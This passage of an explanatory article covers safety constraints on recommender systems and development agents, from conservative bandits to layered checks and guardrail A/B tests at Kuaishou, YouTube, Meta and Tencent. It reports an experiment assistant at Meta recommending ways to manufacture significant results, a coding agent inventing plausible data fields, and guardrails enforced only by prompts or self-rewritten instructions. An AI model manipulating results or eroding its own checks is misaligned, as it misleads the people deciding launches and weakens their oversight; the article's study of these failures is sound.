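Per-step limits shrink the list of actions the agent can choose from, but the lost reward can be small if a good action always stays on the list. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) proves this for sequential recommendation. If the restricted list always contains an action whose long-run value is within ε of the best, the best restricted policy loses at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, that is ten times ε. The theorem bounds lost reward and doesn't identify unsafe actions, so somebody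 still has to decide which actions those are.

### Never far behind the baseline

Another approach sets the limit by comparison with the baseline policy, which is the serving policy already in use. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its home page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their condition is that, after every round t,

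expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀,

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round and α is the fraction that the company is willing to lose.

Under this rule, each time the agent plays the baseline action, it earns μ₀ but needs only (1 − α)μ₀, which leaves a surplus of αμ₀ to cover losses from exploration. At α = 0.05, the surplus is 0.05μ₀ per baseline play. An untried action might earn nothing, a shortfall of 0.95μ₀, so the agent can try one only after 19 baseline plays. If it does earn nothing, the total after 20 rounds is 19μ₀, exactly 95% of what the baseline would have earned.

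Exploration requires fewer baseline plays as the agent learns. Once the agent is confident that a new page earns at least 90% of what the baseline does, another trial can reduce the savings by at most 0.05μ₀, which one baseline play restores. Once it is confident that the page earns at least 95%, trials no longer reduce the savings.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses two estimates of each action's average reward: the highest and the lowest that are plausible given the data. The highest is called the upper confidence bound (UCB), and the ordinary UCB method always picks the action with the highest bound. Conservative UCB starts with the same choice, then uses the lowest plausible rewards to check whether the account might go below zero. If it might, the algorithm takes the baseline action instead. The condition holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where the company chooses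 δ.

Researchers measure the effect of such caution by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. For Conservative UCB, Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint adds regret of at most the order of KL/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives and L grows roughly with the logarithm of time. Halving α therefore doubles the bound. They also prove that, apart from the factor L, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. A simpler method, which plays only the baseline until it has built up enough margin to cover any later loss, does worse because its caution multiplies the ordinary regret instead of adding to it.

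*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to agents that receive information about each user before choosing. The extended method assumes that reward depends linearly on known features of the user and the action. The added regret then eventually stops growing, because the agent needs the fallback only a limited number of times. In a simulation with 100 actions, the conservative agent kept to the limit in all of the first 1,000 rounds, while the ordinary one broke it in many, especially when α was small. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach to agents that know only a probability distribution over the context, such as a farm adviser working from a weather forecast.

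In practice these agents can be too cautious. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, gave a simulated agent exact knowledge of its account, and the agent's regret was almost the same as without the constraint. Most of the added regret therefore came from pessimistic estimates rather than the limit itself. They tightened the estimates and let the agent choose the most promising action that passes the check, instead of going straight back to the baseline. They also studied a rule that applies only at fixed checkpoints, such as a manager's review every few days. The constraint adds less regret as the checkpoints move further apart, but the agent can do badly between them.

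Conservative bandits protect only the reward, so if the reward is clicks, the guarantee permits an agent to upset people as long as they keep clicking. A company could use the method to protect users by making the guarded quantity the share of people who keep notifications on, but it would have to choose α carefully. If 0.2% of people opt out each week under the baseline, that share is 99.8%, and α = 0.05 would let it fall to 94.8%, or 5.2% opt-outs a week. Holding opt-outs to 0.5% would require an α of about 0.003, and the bound on added regret, which is proportional to 1/α, would be about 17 times as large.

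### When actions change the user

A bandit algorithm relies on the baseline action always being a safe fallback, which may not hold if earlier actions have changed the user. Suppose a burst of messages has made a user 6% less responsive, and the effect lasts. The baseline action now yields 0.94μ₀, while the rule at α = 0.05 requires 0.95μ₀ per round. Each baseline play then increases the shortfall, and the agent has no safe action left.

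*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem. An action can look safe for a single step and still lead to a state from which the agent can't meet the condition. The agent also has to compare itself with a hypothetical history in which the baseline ran from the start and the user ended up in a different state.

Even stating the condition becomes difficult. Garcelon and colleagues apply it to the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the agent has used, having rejected three alternatives. The policies' long-run average rewards can be far from what the agent has received at any given point. If the condition compared the rewards that the agent and the baseline actually receive, bad luck could make even the best policy fail. (*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does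 constrain the rewards received, but in bandits whose baseline gives a known, constant reward.) The third alternative was an average over everything the learning algorithm might have done, which the agent can't estimate because it observes only one history. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm estimates how users move between states and runs a new policy only if a pessimistic calculation shows that the condition will hold. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

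The proof assumes that the MDP is ergodic, which means that under any policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so the effects of any mistake are temporary. This assumption poorly describes people who have deleted an app, or the X users who kept following new accounts after the algorithm was turned off. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a change in the user is permanent.

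### Testing a new policy on old logs

The methods described so far learn while serving people. Another approach learns from records of what the old policy did and releases a new policy only if the records support it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh called this high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. Thomas and other colleagues later generalised the idea under the name Seldonian algorithms. The people who commission such an algorithm define the behaviour they want to avoid and the highest probability δ of a mistake that they will tolerate. The algorithm must return an acceptable policy with probability at least 1 − δ, or report that it found none.

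A typical version splits the logs in two. It uses the first part to find a promising candidate policy and the second to estimate the candidate's effect, with a confidence bound. If the bound satisfies the limit, the candidate passes. Otherwise the old policy stays in place. The test needs separate data because a search through thousands of candidates tends to pick one that looks good by chance in the data used for the search, and it would look good again if tested on the same data.

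The candidate hasn't served anyone yet, so the algorithm must work out its effect from decisions that another policy made. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged decisions that the new policy would make more often:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / b(aᵢ|xᵢ)] yᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the user's situation in the i-th record, aᵢ is the action taken and yᵢ is the outcome. The weight is the probability of that action under the new policy π divided by its probability under the old policy b. If the logged probabilities are right, the estimate is correct on average.

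Suppose an old policy sends a second weekly message to a random 10% of users, and a candidate policy would send it to everyone (the numbers are again invented). In 10,000 weekly records, 1,000 users received the second message and 4 of them opted out. Each of the 1,000 has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 9,000 have a weight of 0. The candidate's estimated opt-out rate is 4 × 10/10,000 = 0.4%, which is below a cap of 0.5%.

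But the estimate is based on only four people. A standard approximation puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.73%, and methods better suited to such small counts put it higher. The candidate therefore fails and the old policy stays, even though the new one may well be acceptable. If the estimate remained at 0.4%, it would take about 108,000 records to bring the bound below 0.5%. A direct trial would need only about 11,000 records, but it would expose users to a policy that might be harmful.

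The problem gets much worse with sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. If the old policy picks a new random 10% of users each week to receive the second message, only one user in 10,000 receives it four weeks in a row. In a log of 10,000 users, the estimate for a policy that sends it in all four weeks would depend on roughly one person with a weight of 10,000. Capping the weights makes estimates steadier but biases them. And if the old policy never took some action, the logs contain no evidence about that action's effects. LinkedIn's week of random exploration avoided this last problem, but some of the messages it sent were badly chosen.

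Kazerouni and colleagues compare using the logs directly with building a simulator from them. They think direct use suits online marketing, where data are plentiful, and simulators suit problems where data are scarce but people understand the system well. With a simulator, the guarantee has to allow for the simulator's errors, which would be hard for a model of how notifications change a person's habits.

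Constraints can also shape the search for a candidate. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) uses existing data to learn a policy that maximises one outcome while capping the rate of an adverse event. It uses a version of the Lagrangian and searches over a list of penalty weights that the analyst supplies. The true rates are unknown, so it uses estimates, and the quality of the result depends on their accuracy.

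### A recommender with a different limit for each user

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains film and game recommendation chatbots to avoid content that would upset the particular user. Someone with a needle phobia and someone who can't watch animals die need different limits, so a cap on average harm across all users would help neither much.

The team collected real requests for recommendations from Reddit. For each one, a language model inferred the user's sensitivity from the conversation, using a list of 20 sensitivities for films or 10 for games. The team rated films using IMDb's parental guide and DoesTheDogDie, a site where volunteers tag upsetting content, and rated games using official age ratings and content descriptions. This gave every title a risk score between 0 and 1 for each sensitivity. A recommendation counted as a violation if its score reached 0.66, roughly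 moderate severity.

Training had two stages. In the first, the chatbot learned from examples in which the database had already removed unsafe titles and the text gave the reason for each removal. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for naming titles that Reddit users had recommended and for listing exactly ten, and penalised violations. The penalty for an unsafe title was 1 in first place and 0.5 in third, because people pay more attention to the top of a list. The algorithm rescaled each kind of reward separately before adding them, because matches with the Reddit answers were rare and the more frequent penalties could otherwise have outweighed them.

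In the table, violations are the share of the top five recommendations that broke the user's limit. Recall is the share of the Reddit recommendations that appeared in the chatbot's top ten.

| System | Film violations | Film recall | Game violations | Game recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no added training | 35.1% | 13.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 21.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
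| Llama-3.1-8B after stage one | 2.2% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after both stages | 1.2% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 29.1% |

For films, the filtered examples produced nearly all of the improvement. The penalty roughly halved the remaining violations, and recall rose slightly. Results for games were less consistent. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, still had 7.7% violations after both stages, more than GPT-5.2 and more than the 1.9% it had before training. Before training, however, it had hardly ever named a game in the catalogue, and Hao and colleagues warn that a system can appear safe because the database can't match its recommendations.

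None of the rival systems had a safety mechanism. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training is better than filtering GPT-5.2's list with the same database, which would remove every violation the database can detect. The database also supplied the training examples, the penalty and the main measure of success, so any gaps in it would affect all three.

Hao and colleagues had human raters audit 150 cases, and the raters found violations in about 0.4% of the recommendations from two trained models. But in a separate audit of 50 test cases, they judged that the Reddit recommendations kept as correct answers respected the user's limit only 74% of the time, which is worrying because the benchmark treats those answers as safe.

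SafeCRS's limits sound strict, but it enforces them with a soft penalty and offers no guarantee about the violations that remain. Its tests used recorded conversations, so they don't show how people would have reacted to the recommendations.

### What the guarantees take for granted

Every guarantee above applies only to a cost that somebody has defined and the system can measure. If the cost is the number of opt-outs, which are easy to count, a person who feels worse but leaves notifications on adds nothing to it. If the company adds a survey question about how users feel, the limit either covers only those who answer or relies on a model's predictions of the other users' answers.

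The methods that fall back on the old policy also assume that it is safe. If a company's baseline is a feed ranked by engagement, each fallback restores that feed and any harm it does. The baseline can also drift. Suppose a rule lets each release lower some measure of users' welfare by up to 5%, and each release then becomes the baseline for the next. After ten releases, the measure could stand at 60% of its original value without any release breaking the rule. A development agent that produces releases quickly would reach that point sooner. Tests on live traffic face a similar problem when each one compares a change only with the previous version.

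The last assumption is that users keep responding as they did when the system collected its data. A redesign of the app can break this assumption, since old logs describe how people reacted to the old design. The agent can also break it by driving people away. Suppose the busy policy's 0.8% opt-out rate is an average over two groups. One user in five is sensitive and has a 3% chance of opting out each week, and the others have a 0.25% chance. After a year of the busy policy, about four-fifths of the sensitive users have opted out, and the rate among the remaining users is 0.4%. The policy now meets a cap of 0.5% although it has not changed. An agent that updates its multiplier every week would reduce the penalty on opt-outs as the rate fell, and send more messages. To prevent this, the company would have to measure opt-outs among everyone who started with notifications on, or apply the cap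 separately to a steady sample of new users.

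## How are checks layered around an agent that changes a live product?

A limit inside a learning algorithm offers little protection if a development agent can rewrite the algorithm. Companies therefore also put checks between the agent's proposals and the product's users. Programs, language models and engineers each carry out some of these checks.

### One change at Kuaishou

AgentX, Kuaishou's development agent, consists of several language-model agents that propose changes to the company's video app, write the code and judge the results of live tests. *AgentX* describes a case in which the agents had to increase watch time without harming users' experience. They proposed five ideas and chose to rank a video higher if people tend to share, save or replay it after watching. The idea had a known risk, because clickbait also gets shared.

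An idea like this first goes to a validation agent, which checks that it serves the stated objective, stays within the permitted scope, doesn't repeat an old experiment and involves only settings that are available for testing. The agent can shortlist at most two ideas per round, and a human reviewer then approves, revises, defers or rejects each one.

A coding agent writes the change. In this case, the change multiplied each video's existing score by 1 + βP, where P measures sharing, saving and replaying, and β sets the size of the boost. The agent used to invent data fields with plausible names, and code that used them could pass a quick review while reading meaningless data. Kuaishou now requires the agent to look up each field before using it. Other programs check the syntax, and a trial run tests the whole change. Every new feature must also sit behind a switch that is off by default,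 so that adding the code changes nothing for users.

The release system accepts changes only to settings on an engineering whitelist. It gives each experiment its own group of users so that experiments don't interfere with each other. A canary release then exposes a small share of traffic to the change for a minimum period. If monitoring detects instability, the system stops the rollout.

A change that passes the canary release goes into a full comparison with a control group. The agent uses only complete days of data and, where it can, corrects for pre-existing differences between the groups. If some data are missing, it shortens or moves the period it analyses instead of drawing a conclusion from an incomplete query. It then returns a verdict of KEEP, EXTEND (for a test that needs longer) or DISCARD.

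In the sharing example, the first version raised watch time by only 0.021%, which could have been chance. Active devices fell by 0.023%, and use among people aged 18 to 30 fell by 0.032%. The agents concluded that the boost was probably promoting clickbait along with good videos. Their second version ignored values of P below a threshold, varied the boost with how active each user was, and started from a score designed around watch time. Watch time rose by 0.071%, and measures of user experience stayed stable. The agents found out that the boost needed a filter by first testing the unfiltered version on some users.

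### When a gain can outweigh a guardrail

The live comparison covers the target and also guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a stated margin, even if it improves other metrics. *AgentX* calls its procedure a "guardrail veto", but the procedure is more lenient than this definition.

| Guardrail result | What happens |
|---|---|
| Severe fall | The system blocks the change |
| Moderate fall | The change goes to people, who can approve it if the gain is large enough |
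| Movement in an observation-only metric | The system monitors it |

AgentX also combines several business objectives into one score, based on an estimate of lifetime value. A change can still go ahead when one guardrail metric falls, if the combined score looks good. According to Kuaishou, live metrics are noisy, so rejecting a change whenever any single metric falls would block many harmless ones. Each part of the business also has its own guardrails, and an experiment is checked mainly against the guardrails for its part, plus a few stability measures that apply everywhere.

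In the earlier notification example, suppose the system blocks any policy with weekly opt-outs above 1% and sends anything between 0.5% and 1% to reviewers. The busy policy, with 0.8% opt-outs, goes to the reviewers. They might reject it if it adds 1.6 opens per user but approve it if it adds 2.4, even with the same opt-outs. The middle tier therefore works like a soft penalty, and only the 1% limit is a hard constraint. A harm has no weight in the combined score if it doesn't affect any of the business objectives in that score.

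### What the early checks rejected

In three weeks, three copies of AgentX produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 did well enough to qualify for full release.

The review stage mostly worked as a scheduling check, and most of the rejections had nothing to do with safety. Of the 268 ideas that failed before coding, 64.7% needed a setting that was already in use or otherwise unavailable, and 14.5% relied on data that the production system didn't yet supply. Another 7.5% broke a hard constraint, went outside the whitelist or exceeded what the agent could do. Only 1.2%, about three ideas, failed because of a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail or a likely null result. That figure may understate the number of risky ideas, because Kuaishou recorded one reason per idea and gave priority to settings conflicts.

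The live tests rejected many more changes than the other checks did. Users in 90 of the 100 tests received a change that didn't qualify for release. The published counts don't separate changes that worsened a guardrail metric from those that had no useful effect, so they can't show how much harm the live tests detected or caused.

### Why order matters

If a change has to pass every check, the order of the checks affects the cost but not which changes survive. Independent checks cost least on average when they are run in increasing order of cost divided by the chance of rejection. Suppose an automatic code check costs $1 and rejects 20% of changes, while a human review costs $50 and rejects 60%. Their ratios are 5 and about 83. Running the code check first costs an average of $1 + 0.8 × $50 = $41 per change, while running the review first costs $50 + 0.4 × $1 = $50.40.

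AgentX's largest loss came from a check that takes little effort but ran too late. Its agents worked on about 173 ideas before the validation stage found that the settings for those ideas were unavailable. *AgentX* recommends checking for these conflicts before the agents start generating ideas.

The order of the checks also affects how many people encounter harmful changes. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful changes, and each live test covers 500,000 people (all numbers here are invented). If every change goes straight to a test, there are 5 million exposures. If checks on the proposals and code catch eight of the ten first, there are 1 million. If a canary release to 10,000 people then catches one of the remaining two, the total falls to 510,000. Checks that expose users should come last because a company can't undo what a user has already seen.

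Canary releases work best for harms that appear quickly, such as crashes. A change that gradually tires people of their notifications could pass a canary period of a few hours without visible effect.

A way to reverse the change has to exist before release, because building one during an emergency takes time and may introduce new errors. AgentX provides this through switches that are off by default. Its instructions also require any new setting to start with the control group's existing value, so that only the experimental group gets something different. Turning off a switch restores the software but, as the experiment on X showed, may not undo the change's effects on users.

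### Where people make the decisions

YouTube's system involves people less than Kuaishou's does. Its offline agent runs every five minutes, proposing changes and testing them on recorded data. Its online agent runs once a day to rank the candidates, assign live traffic to the best and end experiments that no longer look promising. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers need only supply the initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. In this workflow, users receive a change before anyone has to approve it.

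The offline agent takes on several specialist roles, which the engineers call personas, and one of these rewrites the reward. It searches the logs for patterns, such as a link between sharing a video and watching for longer, and turns them into new reward formulas. It compares the formulas by how closely a model's predictions of each one match some other sign of engagement, such as long watches. Comparing them by how well the model learns to predict each one would favour easy targets like clicks over more useful ones that are harder to predict.

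One of its formulas multiplied the old reward by a new factor for whether the user was actively engaging with the site. In live tests, this raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and a metric for that part of the site by 0.17%. But if the offline check also measures engagement, it can't catch a reward that keeps people watching videos they later regret. When the agent tuned four numerical settings in the reward, it used only live experiments, so each setting was first tested on users.

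The two-agent system at YouTube runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process. A final human review can still stop a bad release, but it can't protect the people in the experiments, and each reviewer has more results to read.

*CORAL*, from Meta, narrows the agent's choices instead. Every three days, a language model reviews how well each part of a recommender is performing and proposes adjustments, such as giving one source of candidate videos a larger share of the retrieval budget. The model can choose only from a fixed range or menu for each part. If the proposal exceeds the total budget, an optimiser replaces it with the closest one that doesn't. For example, if the budget is 100 units and the model proposes 60 for one source and 50 for another, an optimiser using ordinary geometric distance would return 55 and 45.

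The new settings then go live without prior approval, while a person supervises. The engineers plan to replace this supervision gradually with automatic guardrails as they gain confidence in the agent. Measurement has to continue because the agent's changes do not always help. In the second of three rounds on a video service, the agent moved the budget too aggressively and gained nothing measurable. The allocation it reached in the third round raised viewing sessions by 0.16%. The optimiser guarantees only that the service stays within its budget, so it would accept an allocation that met this limit but harmed users.

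If the agent measures each step from the latest setting, a limit on step size still allows gradual drift, as replacing a baseline at every release does. A fixed range around the original value prevents this.

*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform that ran for 78 days across three parts of Tencent's business. People make decisions at set points in a process that the agent can't redesign. When a training run fails, a language model reads the logs, suggests a cause and drafts new settings. An operator receives these on a card in the company's chat system and can approve them, reject them or supply different ones. The system records who approved what and when. If the model rates its own confidence below 0.4, the system disables the approve button and the operator has to write the settings by hand.

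Ao and colleagues reject the common idea of asking a person only when the model is unsure. In their experience, a model could give a coherent diagnosis that broke a business rule it had not been given. Operators also had reasons that nobody had written down, such as an upcoming campaign. The evidence on the approval cards is thin, coming from a pilot with 16 runs and two test accounts, and nobody answered the card in one run. Ao and colleagues also had the impression that campaign managers treated the model's suggestions as authoritative, whereas engineers treated them as guesses to edit. If that holds in regular use, the value of an approval step depends heavily on who approves.

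Meta's experiment assistant cannot change the product. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues built it to help employees retrieve and interpret test results, and employees decide whether to launch (*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, 2026). The language model chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code computes every number in the tables and charts.

People still made the decision, but the agent influenced it. In some sessions, the assistant recommended ways to manufacture a positive result, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Some employees requested this directly, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period was statistically significant. These searches once took an analyst hours, and the assistant made them almost effortless. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches and asks teams to base launch decisions on the metrics,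 success criteria and duration they chose before the test began.

People can also set limits before the search starts and then let it run. In *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Kuaishou system for improving recommendation models, experts choose the objective, the validation metric and the kinds of edit the agent may try. The system then keeps whichever version scores best on recorded data. The results of its seven-day live test cover advertising value, revenue and exposure, but not users' experience. In a setup like this, experts can protect users only through the objective, the metric or the list of allowed edits.

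### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Some of these limits are programs that block forbidden actions. Others are sentences in a language model's prompt, which the model may misread, ignore or override in favour of another instruction. The two can look alike in a system diagram.

YouTube's only published guardrail is an instruction in the online agent's prompt to maintain safety by enforcing limits such as "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%", without naming the metric. The formal constraint covers system matters such as training cost. Wang and colleagues don't describe any program that would stop an experiment if the agent gave a high rank to a candidate that exceeded the 1% limit. YouTube may have other release controls, but the final human review is the only backstop in the published workflow.

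| Limit | Described by | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change only whitelisted settings | *AgentX* | Release software |
| Running costs stay within the budget | *CORAL* | Optimiser |
| Every table and chart in a report comes from an analysis tool | Daley and colleagues | Report software |
| Nobody can approve a suggestion made with low confidence | Ao and colleagues | Approval software |
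| A guardrail metric rises by no more than 1% | Wang and colleagues | Prompt |
| A person creates each A/B test and authorises its rollout | *AgentX* | Prompt |
| The agent checks data quality whenever it fetches results | Daley and colleagues | Prompt |
| Engineers review sensitive code | Ao and colleagues | Team convention |

The table shows the mechanism that each source describes, and a company may back up a prompt with access controls that it doesn't mention. Without such controls, the difference between a prompt and a software check matters most when something goes wrong. If Meta's assistant asks for data from outside an experiment's dates, the software rejects the request and the error is visible. But the assistant also loads some of its instructions only when they seem relevant. Daley and colleagues point out that it can't follow an instruction it never loaded, and that nothing alerts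 anyone to the omission. When they connected the same assistant to a question-and-answer forum, where software couldn't check its output against a template, its answers became noticeably less accurate.

AgentX also includes a process that uses past failures to rewrite the instructions of one agent at a time, including its validation rules. It runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and adopts the new ones only if they score better by a set margin. Every edit must also preserve the rules on human review and on which tools the agent may use. The comparison is a sensible precaution, since one rewrite reduced a score from 3.67 to 1.80. But it depends on the tasks and scoring rules, which language models also write. A rule that protects users could disappear if none of the test tasks needed it, unless it was one of the rules that edits must preserve.

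Code is also limited because it enforces only the rules somebody has specified, using whatever numbers it receives. Tencent's approval software reliably blocks suggestions with a confidence score below 0.4, but the model supplies that score, so a bad suggestion with a high score gets through. On another Tencent service, operators set a weight for each item on a payment page, within approved bounds. Ao and colleagues found that the weight in use for one item was 67 times lower than the configured one, because a separate system had altered it. A check that read only the configured value would have missed this. A limit in code therefore has to apply at the point where the system serves the user, or somebody has to keep comparing the settings with what users receive.

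### What several checks add up to

How much protection layered checks add depends on how often they miss the same harmful changes. If three checks each catch 80% of harmful changes and their failures are independent, 0.8% get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three miss the same changes, 20% get through, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose one harmful change in ten causes a kind of harm that none of the checks can detect, perhaps because no metric records it. Each check still catches 80% of harmful changes overall, so it must catch about 89% of the detectable ones. If failures on those are independent, the share that gets through is

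0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 10.1%.

| How the checks fail | Harmful changes missed by three checks | Missed by four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Independently, except for one harmful change in ten that all of them miss | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Always on the same changes | 20% | 20% |

If all three checks miss the same 10% of harmful changes, about twelve times as many get through as multiplying the checks' individual miss rates suggests, and adding a fourth check of the same kind barely helps.

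Extra checks also block good changes. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of them, three independent checks reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and four reject about 19%. If the checks all wrongly reject the same changes, the total stays at 5%. A company that adds a check that misses the same harms as the others could therefore lose more good changes while catching almost no additional harm.

The number of harmful changes that get past the checks grows with the number of experiments. An agent that runs 100 experiments a week runs 5,200 a year. If 2% were harmful (an invented figure), that would be 104 harmful changes. About one a year would get past three independent checks, about ten past three checks with the shared blind spot, and 21 past checks that always fail together. A human team running ten experiments a week with the same checks would let through a tenth as many. To keep the number of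 harmful releases constant, a company that speeds up experiments tenfold has to cut the share of harmful changes its checks miss to a tenth.

The checks in the published systems may not be independent. YouTube's two agents use the same prompt template and the same record of past experiments, and the engineers at the end of the process review metrics that the online agent collected. AgentX's agents share a knowledge base. Campaign managers who defer to a model's diagnosis repeat its mistakes. A person who reads only a system's metrics is also no more likely than the agent to notice a harm that those metrics don't record.

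AgentX tries to make its checks more independent in a separate branch that tests new model designs. Several expert agents judge each proposal without seeing one another's opinions or the history of earlier experiments. A program then counts their votes and requires a two-thirds majority. Hiding the opinions stops the agents from copying each other, but agents built on the same language model could still make the same mistakes.

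The same branch also requires an agent to state, before each experiment, how the change should work and what the training logs should show if it does. In one case, a new component slightly improved the model's accuracy, but the logs showed that the component was almost inactive, so the system did not count the gain. After a one-line correction, the component worked as intended and the improvement was about seven times as large. A reviewer looking only at accuracy would have counted the first version as a success. A comparable check for harm to users would need evidence from measures the agent isn't already optimising, such as complaints or interviews with people who stopped using the product.

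## What can a live test of a guardrail metric prove?

Checks on proposals and code can't measure how people will respond to a change, so companies rely on A/B tests. An A/B test randomly assigns users to get the change or not, which makes the two groups alike on average. If their responses then differ by more than chance would explain, the change is the likely cause. The test gives an estimated effect and a standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. Quadrupling the number of users halves the standard error.

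### Finding no harm and ruling harm out

Suppose the guardrail metric is the number of users who keep notifications on, and the company will tolerate a fall of at most 0.5%. The table shows three invented tests. The worst plausible change is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, and the true change is worse than this in 5% of tests.

| Test | Estimated change | Standard error | Worst plausible change | Significant fall found? | Fall of 0.5% ruled out? |
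|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3% | 0.4% | −0.96% | No | No |
| B | −0.3% | 0.1% | −0.46% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.0% | 0.2% | −0.33% | No | Yes |

Test A found no significant harm, but only because it had too few users to detect much. Test B, with sixteen times as many users, shows that the change does some harm, but less than the margin. A company that checks only for significant harm would approve A and reject B, although the worst plausible fall is twice as large in A.

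A non-inferiority test asks whether the data rule out harm as large as the margin. If δ is the true change in the metric and m is the margin, the hypotheses are

H₀: δ ≤ −m (the metric falls by the margin or more)

H₁: δ > −m (any fall is smaller than the margin).

The change passes only if the data reject H₀, so the burden of proof is on the change. An ordinary test for deterioration presumes the opposite, δ ≥ 0, and raises an alarm only if the data reject that. With too few users, a harmful change will often pass the deterioration test, and even a harmless one will often fail the non-inferiority test.

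### Spotify's decision rule

Companies track many metrics at once, so they need a rule for combining the results. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule, which is to recommend releasing a change only if all four conditions in the table hold.

| Type of metric | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one improves significantly |
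| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every one passes its non-inferiority test |
| Deterioration | Share of users whose app crashes | None worsens significantly |
| Quality | Whether the two groups have the planned sizes | No check fails |

Spotify also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration. This catches cases like test B, where the data show clear harm but the change passes because the margin is generous. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deterioration test that raises no alarm is not evidence of safety. Spotify uses these tests for some metrics because they don't require experimenters to choose a margin.

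Testing several metrics usually calls for a stricter standard on each, since every extra test adds a chance of a false result. This applies to the success metrics, because one improvement is enough for the change to count as a success. In a simulation with five independent success metrics, a change with no effect appeared to improve at least one of them 23% of the time. Dividing the 5% error rate among the five tests reduced this to 5%.

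Guardrails don't need this correction for multiple testing, because a change must pass all of them. If a change lowers podcast listening by more than the margin, it can be approved only if the podcast test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more guardrails can't raise that chance.

Multiple guardrails need a correction for power, which is the chance that a test passes a change that deserves to pass. Suppose a change is harmless and each of five independent guardrails has 80% power. The chance that all five pass is 0.8⁵, or 33%. To get at least 80% overall, the company divides the permitted 20% failure rate by five and designs each test for 96% power. All five then pass with probability 0.96⁵, or about 82%. By the standard formula, each test needs about 86% more users than it would at 80% power.

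The full simulation had five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks. When the metrics were independent, a truly beneficial change passed the release rule only 26% of the time without corrections and 86% with them.

Low power can weaken safety, even though a low-powered test blocks good changes rather than letting bad ones through. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, experimenters hesitate to include some metrics as guardrails because the tests would need too many users. They may still look at those metrics when deciding, but without controlling the error rate. They can also reduce the number of users needed by widening the margin, since doubling it cuts that number to a quarter. A development agent that could set its own margins could do the same.

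### Reading the results every day

An ordinary test has a 5% error rate only if the team reads it once, on a date fixed in advance. Live results arrive every day, and each extra reading adds another chance of a false positive. If a team reads the test ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the error rate is about 19%. A team that approves a change on the first day it passes a guardrail test will therefore approve harmful changes more often than the 5% rate implies.

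Waiting until the planned end avoids this, but if the change is harmful, half of the users in the test keep receiving it until then. A sequential test allows early decisions without raising the error rate.

### A sequential test, step by step

The statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (Ho and Thomas, 2026) adapts it for experiments at the software company Atlassian. The test would work as follows for the notification guardrail.

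The company first chooses two possibilities to compare, here no change in the metric and a fall of m = 0.5%. It then sets the error rates, such as a 5% chance of approving a change that causes this fall and a 20% chance of stopping one that leaves the metric unchanged.

Each day, it calculates a score:

C = (m/s²)(d − m/2),

where d is the estimated fall so far and s is its standard error. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, namely how many times more probable the data are if the metric fell by m than if it didn't change. It is positive when the estimated fall is more than half of m and negative when it is less.

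The company stops the change if C reaches ln(0.95/0.20) = 1.56 and approves it if C falls to ln(0.05/0.80) = −2.77. The test continues while C is between these values. In the invented example below, the standard error is 0.5% divided by the square root of the number of days the test has run.

| Day | Estimated fall so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.10 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.10% | −0.60 | Continue |
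| 3 | 0.15% | −0.60 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.05% | −1.60 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.02% | −2.30 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.01% | −2.88 | Approve |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take just over six days. If the company could check the score continuously, the sequential test would take just under four days on average for a harmless change.

Repeated readings don't raise the error rate. Approval requires the data to be 16 times more probable under no change than under a fall of 0.5%. If the metric really did fall by 0.5%, the ratio of these two probabilities would still average 1 on every day of the test. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and always averages 1 has at most a 1 in 16 chance of ever reaching 16. The chance of approving such a fall is therefore at most 6.25% however often anyone looks, and the stopping boundary reduces it to about 5%.

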